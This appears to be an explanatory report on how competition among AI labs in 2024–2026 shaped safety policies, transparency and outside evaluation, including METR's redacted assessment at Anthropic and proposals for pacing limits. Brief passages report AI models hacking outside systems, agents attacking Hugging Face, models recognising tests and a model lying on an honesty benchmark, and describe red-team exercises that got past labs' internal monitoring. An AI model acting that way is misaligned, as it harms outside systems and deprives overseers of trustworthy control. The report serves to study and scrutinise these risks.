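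The argument also applies better to some dangers than to others. A criminal needs only one unprotected model, so a second may add little danger. But a lab that might lose control of its own model adds danger whatever its rivals do. If two careless labs each have an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of a model in a given year, the chance that at least one does is almost 10 percent.

These clauses show that companies plan for the possibility of a race to the bottom, but not that any company has lowered its safeguards because of one.

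### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic loosened parts of its policy in several steps, usually adding something at the same time:

| Date | Looser | Anthropic's reason | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | At most six months of model improvements between full assessments, up from three | Frequent testing left too little time to improve the tests | A new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
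| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels | A new threshold for help with state weapons programmes |
| May 2025 | Security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and theft was not the main danger | None recorded |
| February 2026 | No unconditional promise to pause | Rivals might continue without strong safeguards | Public risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

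The reasons Anthropic recorded for the earlier changes were technical. In February 2026, it cited competition openly.

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised that if a model in training became capable enough to need stronger security, "we will pause training" until that security was in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following [the recommendations] unilaterally".

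Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

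Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when the race models predict the most pressure to cut corners. Public rankings from late 2026 suggest that Anthropic has no large lead, at least among released models, and strong evidence about every rival's safety would be hard to get. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February, and the July version still has an appendix on competitors.

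Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It argued that if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It had also found that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic added that some safeguards might be impossible without government help, citing a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

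Karnofsky, who argued for the change, worried about how a strict promise affected the company's own judgment. He wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Admitting to those capabilities could have forced a very expensive slowdown. He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure, but his account suggests that a strict promise can make a company's tests less trustworthy when the company judges the results itself.

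Critics see the revision as a broken promise. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats it as a question of trust, because Anthropic had committed not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate commitments that threatened their returns.

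Gan's model supports Anthropic's argument about pausing alone, because one lab's restraint in the model achieves only a fraction of what a common rule would. But the difficulty was foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when it is hard to keep. Anthropic also acknowledged that no developer had yet paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards. It had introduced its existing safeguards on its own, at what it called reasonable cost.

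The revision is strong evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, because Anthropic told Business Insider that "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation had influenced the decision, according to Firstpost. The revision is weaker evidence about what Anthropic does in practice, since the company withdrew the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

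### Whether companies keep their promises

There has been little independent checking of whether companies follow their policies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several suspected breaches found by the Midas Project, a watchdog group.

In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied at least half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for programming.

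GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was OpenAI's first model with "high" hacking ability. The company's policy appeared to require safeguards against misaligned behaviour in such a model. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods, but it had no robust way to measure that ability.

In the same month, Google updated Deep Think, a version of Gemini. The updated version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, while the model Google said it was based on had scored 31.1 percent. Google's policy called for new evaluations after a material increase in performance, but the company at first cited its evaluations of the older model. It later said it had done further safety tests.

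xAI's case is the clearest because its limit was a number. The other two depend on how one reads the policy, and no outside body could settle the question before release. A watchdog that looks for breaches also cannot show how often companies comply, and Gallagher does not link any of these decisions to a particular rival's launch.

Laws can also give companies a reason to promise less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety framework they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much less detailed framework to comply with it. Anthropic no longer used its more detailed policy for compliance, so fear of fines probably does not explain why it dropped the promise to pause.

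### The July 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute, a critic of the industry that campaigns to reduce the risks of powerful technology, publishes the broadest comparison of company safety practices. It grades companies twice a year and says it wants to offset competitive pressure by making safety practices easy to compare, so that companies have a reputation to protect (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

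For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), Future of Life Institute staff gathered evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators, such as outside testing and whistleblower protection. Seven experts then graded nine companies in six areas, without fixed weights for the indicators within each area. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, on a scale where 4 is an A.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in winter 2025 | Safety policies | Preparation for extreme risks |
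|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | F |

The three companies that published safety policies first still rank highest, which gives some support to the idea of a race to the top. But they may have published early because they were already more careful. Four of the nine companies had no published policy, so imitation has been limited.

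The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Some of these companies strengthened other parts of their policies. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added earlier warning levels and stricter security against insiders and well-funded criminals, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Meta published a fuller policy and rose from sixth place to fourth. Companies have tended to expand testing and reporting while retreating from promises to stop. Competition would produce this pattern, because a company that stops loses the most when its rivals continue.

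The grades deserve caution. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. The panel also included Robert Trager, who co-wrote Emery-Xu and colleagues' model of technology races. Reviewers relied mostly on public documents and could not verify companies' claims, so a company that did good safety work without publishing it would score badly. The institute also added indicators for military use and safety incidents, which makes the grades slightly harder to compare with earlier ones.

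Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safeguards. Anyone can check the finding about pause promises by comparing the old and new policies, so it depends less on the panel's opinions than the grades do.

The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the index was already affecting discussions inside companies. Five of the nine companies answered its survey, which had drawn little interest at first. xAI had answered before but did not this time. Reputation seems to influence companies less if they do not present themselves as careful.

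### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's deal

If a company refuses to allow a dangerous use, the customer may simply go to a rival. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that the Pentagon dropped Anthropic in early 2026 for refusing to allow autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and that hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified military networks.

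OpenAI said that it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. Critics replied that OpenAI's agreement with the government allowed a wide range of military uses, including surveillance of Americans. The effect of Anthropic's refusal depends on how far OpenAI's terms differ from those the government wanted from Anthropic. If they are nearly as broad, the government changed suppliers and few people gained any protection. If OpenAI secured real limits, Anthropic may have helped by making the issue public.

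Within days of Anthropic's refusal, Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store charts, which is some outside evidence for Amodei's view that customers can reward restraint. But the publicity alone may have attracted many of the new users, and a download ranking does not show how many stayed or paid.

Anthropic's restrictions were also fairly narrow. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually dropped earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. When asked about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude. He maintained that the use did not violate the company's limits, because a human had made the final decision.

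Tegmark blames the companies, telling Axios that they had spent years stalling regulation and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. A legal ban on these military uses would have bound both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the government that would have had to pass and enforce it was also the customer.

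## What companies publish and what they keep secret

Most of what outsiders know about labs' testing and safety policies comes from documents the labs chose to publish. Labs used to explain in detail how they built their models. The leading ones now publish mainly what their models can do and some of what their safety tests found.

### From open papers to GPT-4

In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion parameters) and listed the collections of text used to train it. In 2019 the company had held back the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months, but its stated reason was the risk of misuse.

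By March 2023, OpenAI had stopped publishing details that would help a rival build its latest model. Its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at that point. The report still included material that would attract or reassure customers, such as GPT-4's scores on many exams and a long account of its dangers.

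Google disclosed the size of its PaLM model in 2022 but withheld the size of PaLM 2 two months after the GPT-4 report. By then, ChatGPT threatened Google's main business. By contrast, the rival teams in DARPA's speech programme learned one another's best methods every year.

A company that is behind has less to protect, and it can win users and researchers by being open. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 and explained how it had trained the model.

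### Four kinds of information

Competition affects each kind of information differently, depending on who can use it.

| Information | What publishing it does for the company | Usual practice at the leading labs |
|---|---|---|
| How it built a model | Lets rivals copy the method | Mostly secret since 2023 |
| What a released model can do | Attracts customers, staff and investors | Published at length, but the company picks the tests |
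| What safety tests found | Shows care, but may alarm customers or regulators | Partly published |
| Which unreleased models it has, and what they can do | Shows rivals how far ahead or behind it is | Mostly secret, with occasional announcements |

A company may publish some details of its work and withhold others. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave internal figures on how AI was speeding up the company's work. Tom's Hardware reported that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–25. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code run roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

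Nobody had audited these figures, and Anthropic published them days after filing to go public. They would impress investors without helping a rival reproduce the results. But Anthropic also used them to warn that AI might start designing its own successors before most institutions were prepared, so investors may not have been the main audience.

Anthropic also publishes bad news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the company's 186-page report of August 2026 contained a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic did not have to disclose. He was sceptical of these reports at first, and he praises this one on the assumption that Anthropic did not silently leave out the worst. Competition for reputation may explain some of this candour.

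### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to measure disclosure across the industry. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scores developers of foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover what went into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, as well as the model itself and how people use it.

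| Edition | Companies | Who gathered the information | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The researchers | The original 100 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | The companies | The same 100 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies themselves; the researchers for the other six | Partly new, some stricter | 40 or 41 |

The changes in method make it hard to say how much transparency rose and then fell. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) scored only the 14 developers that sent in reports, out of 19 contacted, so some of the rise was probably due to the least cooperative companies dropping out. Part of the rise was also real, because companies disclosed information when the researchers asked for it.

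In the third edition, the average score fell 18 points to 40, according to Wan, Klyman and colleagues' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), or 17 points to 41, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers had made several indicators stricter and added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, so the averages do not show how far any one company's openness declined. But Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* reports that the researchers had to prepare reports for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had supplied their own in 2024. This is better evidence of a retreat than the change in the average.

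In the third edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM scored 95 out of 100, xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and the large frontier developers were in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these large developers want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little reason to seek the top one. IBM is not competing to build the most capable model, so it loses less by explaining its methods. If that is why it scores so well, publishing scores may discourage extreme secrecy, but it will not get the leading labs to reveal what their rivals most want to know.

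The index scores each company on a flagship model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Claude 4 in the third edition. It therefore provides little information about the unreleased models that labs use in their own research.

### Anthropic's figures on AI-led research

During 2026, Anthropic made several statements about how much AI was speeding up its research. The exact figure mattered because the company's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), progress meets this threshold when it is running, or about to run, at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and automated research is plausibly the cause.

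In a February report, Anthropic based its assessment partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because its sample was small.

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and described this as more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

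METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought these models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up in AI R&D at 1.5 or more, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems.) In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, believes the threshold had already been met.

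A true factor of 1.97 would fit all three public statements, although they give readers quite different impressions. Competition does not easily explain the August wording, because a rival would learn nothing useful from "roughly two". Anthropic may have wanted to avoid alarm, or it may have believed that its estimate was too high.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tested these claims. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on training, staff numbers, computing power and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it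 use Claude for free.

METR called the access unprecedented, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised it. The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks:

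| Analysis | Rate of progress since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR says the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier progress was faster than its scores showed, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

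Data on unreleased models changed the result. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. Including newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change look more likely. Outsiders can test public models themselves, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues did for METR two weeks later in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), but they would miss the newest part of the trend.

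METR also looked into why progress had sped up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration, a figure it called very uncertain. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

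*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make very important contributions to the key parts of model training on its own.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers cannot see METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several key measures, or details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Cotra, who did not see the unredacted version, Anthropic also removed METR's reasons for believing that AI is the main cause. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

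METR did not endorse this explanation, and wrote that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

Without the evidence, outsiders can only check whether the published figures fit together. Cotra's reasoning shows how far this can go:

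1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Software research needs both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that number, or about four to nine times.
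3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the speed-up needed by now may be about tenfold.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The match with Cotra's figure is encouraging but weak evidence, because METR gave the polls little weight and Cotra calls her figure very uncertain.

Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR access, which it could have refused. It also let METR say that material had been redacted and which findings depended on it, so readers know roughly what is missing. And it let METR publish the conclusions most likely to cause alarm, which would be odd if the redactions were mainly meant to hide bad news.

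Other reviews support the company's explanation. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reported in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic could have vetoed their entire review but had removed nothing. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR judged the redactions justified on balance after reading the passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Anthropic thus redacted most heavily in material about how to make AI research faster, which is what a rival would most like to know. The comparison is imperfect, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and had less confidential material to reveal.

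METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This division directly measures the trade-off in the race models, and Gan had to assume a figure for it. Until an outsider checks such figures, the public has to rely on what companies say about them. Anthropic's decision is harder to explain by the need to protect methods, because a rough percentage would reveal little about how to train a model. It could, however, embarrass a company that devotes less computing power to safety than people expect.

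### What rivals have disclosed

Anthropic's rivals have also given METR access, mostly to study questions other than the speed of research. In early 2026, METR studied AI agents at Anthropic and three rivals to assess the risk of rogue deployments. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

Anthropic and OpenAI match most closely in the oversight of agents. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee also found new weaknesses. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

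Both companies thus let outsiders publish findings that the companies' monitoring had failed. Such findings can damage a company's reputation, but they do little to help a rival train a better model.

### The case for secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some information could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power.

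The argument that secrecy prevents misuse is strongest for specific weaknesses. If a tester finds a way round a model's safeguards, publishing it before the company has fixed the problem would help criminals more than anyone else. The risk of misuse gives a company much less reason to hide how many days it spent on testing or what share of its computing power it uses for safety.

Trade secrets affect safety as well as profits. If a lab publishes a faster way to train models, less careful developers can use it too. Gan found that racing would stop if every lab shared its discoveries at once, but a lab that publishes alone mostly helps its rivals. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is therefore serious, even though it also suits the company commercially.

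However, secrecy does serious harm in this case because companies are withholding evidence about how close AI is to automating AI research. Governments would need that evidence to decide whether to slow development down.

### Whether confidential disclosure is enough

Anthropic is giving assessors access to information it keeps secret and letting them publish their conclusions. In October 2026 it announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

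Private outside review works well if experts who see the same evidence would agree about what it means. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it, so other experts might have reached a different conclusion. Financial auditors can work in private partly because accounting rules are public. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment.

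Several assessors would provide second opinions if each of them saw the evidence, but they would not be fully independent while companies control their access. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work. Money is less of a problem for METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

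Every organisation that holds a lab's secrets is another target for thieves. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models through METR's account. In May, others searched its systems for weaknesses and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security.

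Governments could go further because they can compel a company to answer. The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz supports the proposal and thinks Congress should ask for the full METR report. Congress could also demand the figures on computing power that METR did not get to check. But if a company discloses evidence to a government confidentially, outside researchers still cannot examine it. Officials may also have interests of their own, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

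Another option would be to publish the redacted evidence after a delay, once rivals have caught up and it is worth less to them. Researchers could then check whether METR had judged it well. But if METR's estimate is right, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, so evidence published after a year's delay might come too late to affect the decisions that depend on it.

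## The attempt by rival companies in 2026 to slow down together

In September 2026 the head of a leading lab publicly asked his competitors to slow down with him. Over the next three months, six companies signed a safety accord, and two of them published figures that labs normally keep secret. The companies had still not agreed on any limit to how fast they would develop AI.

### Amodei's proposal and the first replies

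OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, after delaying it for safety work. On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and he believed this had made progress drastically faster since the summer. He was also alarmed by the agents that had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

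Amodei was not asking anyone to stop training models. He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Current models can, so he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators:** outside assessors working inside each lab check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
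2. **Democratic coordination:** labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed only to embedded evaluators. Evaluators also make a later agreement on speed more credible, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back only if they can see whether their rivals are doing the same.

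The other labs' leaders were open to the idea. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already favoured a slowdown if every competitor joined. Sam Altman said in late September that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", and in November he endorsed common limits. Elon Musk's xAI signed the September accord. But Amodei had written that some kinds of coordination would need government support, and President Trump repeated that he would not slow the technology down.

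### What the six companies signed

On September 29 Trump met the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* lists Greg Brockman as OpenAI's representative. Altman was speaking at OpenAI's developer conference that day.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing". Basu and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* together describe internal controls, internal audits, external audits and independent oversight by the board. The companies also agreed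 to develop safety standards and best practices.

Several layers of oversight are useful because the people closest to a problem may ignore it. During Altman's speech, Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. More internal controls might not have changed those executives' minds, but an outside auditor or an independent director could at least have asked why they dismissed the warnings.

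The accord creates no legal duties, as Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also sets no limit on the speed of AI development and does not require companies to publish their audit results. A company could therefore fail an audit, keep the result private and continue at full speed without violating the accord.

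The signatories and the government disagreed about what should come next. Amodei called the accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to make the promises binding. A voluntary accord can lead to a law or give officials a reason not to pass one.

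### Outside evaluators at work

Outside testers used to see mainly the finished version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A lab may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. The danger also depends on things testers cannot learn from the model alone, such as whether the lab's monitoring covers every use of it. Models also increasingly recognise tests, so good behaviour during a test is less reassuring. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the points about internal use and monitoring hold for any tester.

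Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's staff had started work there in August, a month before Amodei's essay, so the new commitment partly extended an existing arrangement.

Anthropic also began to publish its own measurements. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic expects these figures to change if labs coordinate on pacing, so repeated snapshots could show whether an agreement was having an effect. Evaluators would need to check the figures, and Anthropic dropped METR's check on computing power midway.

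In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Gyges thinks METR has too few staff and that any authority it has at Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its research centre also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that such ties would probably disqualify an accountant from auditing the company.

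Anthropic's test of independence is mainly financial. It says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This test would not exclude someone whose close friends work there. But a stricter rule would exclude some of the most capable evaluators, because few people outside the labs understand these systems well enough to assess them, and many of those who do have worked with lab employees.

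The problem of authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some large banks. Those supervisors can demand records and order changes, while METR can only make requests and publish what Anthropic allows. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November report, which supports Gyges on this point. But METR did publish its main conclusions, which the public would not otherwise have had.

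By early December, Apollo Research had announced a pilot towards embedded evaluations at OpenAI. The announcement accompanied its paper *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), on which researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic also worked. The practice had therefore begun to spread to Anthropic's closest rival, as Amodei's idea of a race to the top would predict, though the accord's promise of outside audits may have contributed as much.

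### A limit based on pretraining loss

An agreement on speed needs some way to measure progress. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), which included the company's figures for pretraining loss. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

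Labs train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and the training process rewards good results. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts new text after pretraining, and a lower loss means better predictions. The loss is the average of −ln p over all the tokens in that text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

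Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and it is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.904 on OpenAI's test. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, this is a perplexity of 2.5, and the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40 percent. A loss of 0.69 would raise that probability to about 50 percent.

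Small changes in loss have accompanied large changes in what models can do. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know which. He also expects such models to be harder to monitor and better at recognising tests. He proposed that labs agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and stay above it until they reach a concrete safety milestone. One example was a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. The labs would then agree on the next limit and milestone.

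OpenAI's figures suggest there is little time to agree on the details. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The loss would have taken eleven months to cross Pachocki's window, from 0.70 to 0.68, at the old rate, but would take about seven weeks at the new one.

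The acceleration may be partly a result of how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI tested its models on a small set of data from its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this produced the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this explanation, pointing out that OpenAI's pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and a great deal between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

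Labs cannot yet compare their loss figures directly. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,170. If the first splits the passage into 1,300 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If the second splits it into 1,900, its loss per token is 0.62. A limit on loss per token would stop the second model much sooner, although the two predict equally well. Labs could solve this by measuring loss per character on the same test text, and OpenAI employees replied to critics that such adjustments would not be hard.

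### Kaplan's three objections

Twelve days after Pachocki's article, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss figures going back to the first Claude model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called this "responding in kind". Commentators had publicly urged Anthropic to do so, and one had remarked that OpenAI had shared more than Anthropic. Because Anthropic named OpenAI as its reason, this is a clearer example of one lab copying another's openness than most of those in the debate about a race to the top.

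Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as the basis for a limit. The first is that it misses everything a model learns through RL. A Japanese summary of his article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives these figures, in which a higher score on Anthropic's capability index means a more capable model:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
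| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

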